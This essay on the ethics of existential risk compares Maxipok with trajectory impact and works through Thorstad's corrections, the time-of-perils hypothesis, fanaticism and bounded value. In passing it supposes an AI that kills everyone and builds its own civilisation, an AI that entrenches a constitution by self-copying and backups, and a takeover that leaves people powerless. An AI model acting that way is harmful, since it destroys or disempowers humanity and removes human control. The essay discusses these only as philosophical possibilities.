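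They split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript *b* marks the baseline, in which we waste the time or money, and *x* marks the action. The action's overall impact is then

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part is existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

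In their main example, advanced bioweapons give humanity a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and fix more authoritarian control in place, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If *V* is the value of the future without the government:

- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × *V* = +0.01*V*.
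- The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95*V* − *V*) = −0.05*V*.
- The overall impact is −0.04*V*.

Maxipok recommends the government anyway. The trajectory impact doesn't affect its verdict, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The result depends on the size of the extinction risk and on the size and duration of the loss. With a permanent 5% loss, the government is worth having if it removes an extinction risk above 5%. It would therefore be an improvement if the risk were 10%, the figure many people quote for AI. If the future lasts a million years and the authoritarian control ends after 10,000, the average loss is only 0.05%, and the government is well worth having even at a 1% risk.

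When the chance of catastrophe is 10%, cutting it by one percentage point is worth 1% of *V*. Making the future 1% better if humanity survives is worth 0.9% of *V*, almost as much. Whether altruists should work on safety or on institutions therefore depends mostly on which they can change more easily, and nobody has measured this well for either.

### Do futures come in only two kinds?

Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong form of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and nothing we do can give them any other value. If that is true, nobody can make the whole future 5% worse, and trajectory impact is always small.

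Dichotomy has serious arguments in its favour, though it may sound implausible. One is that good civilisations might keep improving. A society decent enough to achieve 1% of what is possible may also be decent enough to notice its mistakes, and could end up achieving 90%.

As people grow richer, they might spend a larger share of their wealth on doing good. Suppose their selfish wants become less urgent as they satisfy them, while their wish to do good stays equally strong however much they give. Someone who spends their first $1 million on themselves and the rest on doing good would give nothing from a fortune of $1 million, but 99.9% of a fortune of $1 billion. If future people are rich enough, they could devote most of their resources to doing good even if their preference for it is weak.

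Another argument is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Any future that didn't find and pursue the best use would then be worth almost nothing compared with one that did. A third argument is that value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to.

MacAskill and Assadi find none of these arguments strong enough. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. Rich people might spend their fortunes on ever more temples to a favourite god. Some selfish wants also don't fade, at least collectively. If everyone wants to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

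It is harder to judge whether the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests experiences vary a lot, but it falls far short of showing that they vary by a factor of a thousand. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, partly because there was no evolutionary pressure to make human happiness as great as it could be.

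Their best objection holds however that question is answered. Different groups might divide up the resources of space. If the groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of them, and the others produce nothing of value, the future achieves 30% of the value that was possible. It would achieve 31% if the good groups had slightly more influence when the resources were divided. The future as a whole could therefore be well short of near-perfect but far from worthless, even if each patch of space is one or the other.

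A defender of Maxipok could answer that such influences fade, as the effects of most historical events seem to, and that only extinction is certain to last. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify a different rule, to keep civilisation going in some form. An AI that killed everyone and built a civilisation of its own would satisfy that rule. They also think some values or institutions are at least as likely to be fixed permanently this century as humanity is to go extinct. Unlike any human dynasty so far, an AI system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed.

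They propose the broader aim of working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This is a better target for someone who accepts their view, but it is harder to use, because people can often agree that extinction would be terrible even when they disagree about which constitution would make the next million years 5% better.

### The value of one safer century

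Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully, and questions the sums. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model by Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and each carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999.

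Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone.

1. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*.
2. If we survive, we get *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, which add up to *v*/*r*.
3. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The result doesn't depend on the risk *r*, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. A greater danger means more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth just one more century of human life. That would still be an excellent thing to do, but it doesn't justify putting survival before everything else.

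The pattern is stranger when the cut is measured in percentage points, because a one-point cut is worth more when the risk is lower. It is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 5% of a century's value if the risk is 20% and 50% if the risk is 2%. In a blog post with the same title, Thorstad says that people who emphasize how high the risks are may have been helping their opponents' case.

Later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value, if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, its square or its cube. Humanity might achieve cubic growth by settling space in every direction at a steady speed.

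| Growth in value | Risk of 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | About 75 million |

Safety is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but this adds much less for people who think every century is dangerous. On their view, reducing the risk in every century doesn't add much value either. If the risk is 20% per century and value doesn't grow, cutting it to 18% in every century forever adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

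### What if the danger passes?

The result is very different if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.1%. Surviving this century then gives us 1,000 centuries' worth of value instead of five. Removing the fraction *f* of this century's risk is therefore worth *f* × 0.2 × 1,000*v* = 200*fv*, which is 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%.

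The next table uses Thorstad's formula to show how this depends on the length of the dangerous period. The figures give the value, in centuries, of removing all of this century's risk.

| Later risk per century | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 30 |

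If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, we probably won't reach safety whatever we do now, so making one century safe helps little. Thorstad compares this to somebody with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do all they can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but they might as well enjoy the days they have if it lasts a year.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how that would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters,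 but Ord puts the existential risk from those at only one in 10,000 this century, against one in six for all existential risks. A small colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

### Would superintelligence end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, which is that a safe superintelligence might end the time of perils, for example by detecting new diseases early, preventing wars and stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival. The risk of creating it also doesn't fit a model in which every century is equally dangerous, because humanity would face that risk when it first built such a system and might never face it again.

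If this hope is realistic, getting the launch right could add hundreds or thousands of centuries to humanity's expected survival. But putting survival first doesn't necessarily mean never launching. Suppose other dangers carry an extinction risk of 1% a century for ever, and only a safe superintelligence could lower it to 0.1%. Expected survival is then 99 centuries without a launch and 999 after a successful one, so launching now is better than never launching if the probability of catastrophe is below about 90%.

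Waiting could be better still. If a century of research would cut the launch risk from 50% to 10%, waiting is worth about 890 centuries, even with the extra 1% risk from other dangers, compared with about 500 for launching at once. Someone who puts survival first should therefore want superintelligence eventually, if it is the only route to lasting safety, but be willing to wait a long time for it.

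The hope that superintelligence will end the danger of extinction also strengthens MacAskill and Assadi's objection. A system able to keep the extinction risk near zero for a million years would need enormous and lasting power, which it could also use to preserve a bad government or a cruel moral code. If the danger does end with superintelligence, the institutions and values it preserves matter as much as our survival. A takeover that left people alive but powerless would be an extreme case. Maxipok already counts that as a catastrophe, but it misses the 5% losses.

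### Three corrections to the sums

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are too high, even if we accept their ethical assumptions. A later version appeared in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

His first correction concerns Bostrom's "millionth of a percentage point", which refers to a change in the total risk over a billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many pessimists expect this century. So this seemingly tiny change would require making millions of future centuries extraordinarily safe, which nobody alive today can do.

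The second is to include other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. In their most favourable model, saving a year of life costs between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad recalculates this cost with a total extinction risk of 20% a century, and assumes that the spending makes only the present century safer. The cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is only 1% a century, the cost is $50 or less, which makes biosecurity more cost-effective than those charities.

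The third correction is to the number of future people. Most estimates assume that the population will stay near the largest number the Earth can support, or grow to fill the stars. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settled at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. That is fewer than four for each person now alive. MacAskill's illustration of a long future on Earth has 50 million billion people.

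The problem remains even if people settle space. Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, assuming that people would eventually spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction was better if the later extinction risk was below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumed that each new colony would grow for 1,000 years before sending out settlers, the limit fell to about 0.15%.

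### Is a 1% chance enough?

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies that these corrections are far too small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring extinction risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us first. Together these make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, but some estimates of the number of future lives run as high as 10⁵², which would still leave 10⁵⁰. Similarly, if there is even a 1% chance that our descendants try to create as many happy people as possible, falling birth rates in other scenarios hardly matter.

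The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar point about the time of perils. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this century. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about 21 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% chance that the risk will fall. Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, and Chappell answers that an inconclusive argument can still matter a great deal.

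Later that month, Thorstad responded in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects to giving a claim a 1% chance without evidence, since anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is more credible, but the versions that produce huge numbers combine the claims that risk is high now, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years without exception.

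He also warns that the expected benefit shrinks each time people make this move. If a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is one in 10 billion. That would reduce Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to an expected one million.

Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not claiming that everyone should accept 1%, and that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He is right that doubting a claim doesn't make it safe to ignore, but Thorstad is right that the probability we give it needs a justification. A probability of 1% doesn't seem too high for the claim that a safe superintelligence would make later extinction very unlikely, since there is a plausible account of how it might do so. I am much less confident that it would then help create 10⁵² happy people, and the higher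 estimates depend on both claims.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be and we maximise expected value, even a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any given certain benefit. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), largely because the alternatives have strange implications of their own.

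Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why it is hard to avoid in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose you have a good future for certain, and somebody offers to make it ten times as good in return for a 1% chance of losing it. That seems a fair deal. They then make the same offer again, and again. After 1,000 rounds, the future on offer is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as good, but the chance of getting it is only one in 23,000. There are three ways to respond:

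- accept every trade, and end up with almost certain ruin
- refuse some trade, even though it would cost very little probability and could bring an arbitrarily large gain
- deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better than the starting point.

Some people would ignore very small probabilities. Condorcet suggested a limit of around one in 100,000 and Borel one in a million, while Bradley Monton's is about one in 2,000 trillion. The chance that work on AI safety averts a catastrophe may not fall below any of these limits. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, and people wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks than that. But a $1,000 share of the same spending has only a one in 100 billion chance. Whether the donor should ignore that chance depends on whether we judge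 the donation or the whole programme, and a sensible rule shouldn't depend on that.

### A good future for certain

The other way to refuse is to put an upper limit on value. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people, with freedom, peace, scientific progress and a restored natural world. Most people would not give up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

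Anyone who would refuse this gamble however good the prize must think that the best possible future is less than 1,000 times as good as the utopia. Someone who adds up lives without limit can't think that, because roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, and a future that copied the utopia around each of them would be 10²² times as good. Even a one in 10²¹ chance of that future would then be better than the guaranteed utopia. The reasoning that makes extinction seem so terrible can therefore also recommend near-certain extinction, in which case Bostrom's two goals of survival and vast future value conflict.

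If value has an upper limit, such gambles with survival are much harder to justify. If the future we could have without superintelligence is at least half as good as the best possible future, launching superintelligence is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 50%. If it is 95% as good, the chance must be at least 95%. These figures assume that the good future without superintelligence is guaranteed, but nuclear weapons or engineered diseases could prevent it.

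The limit also creates problems. The value of an extra happy life would depend on how many there have already been, so we might need to know about ancient Egypt or distant aliens before deciding what to do today. And if the universe already contains a vast number of good lives, anything we do makes only a small difference to the total. A curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the limited view would again imply that we should maximise expected lives.

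It is hard to believe that badness has a limit, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. But if only goodness has a limit, the worst use of 10²² star systems could be 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gave that future a probability above one in 10²² would then have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.
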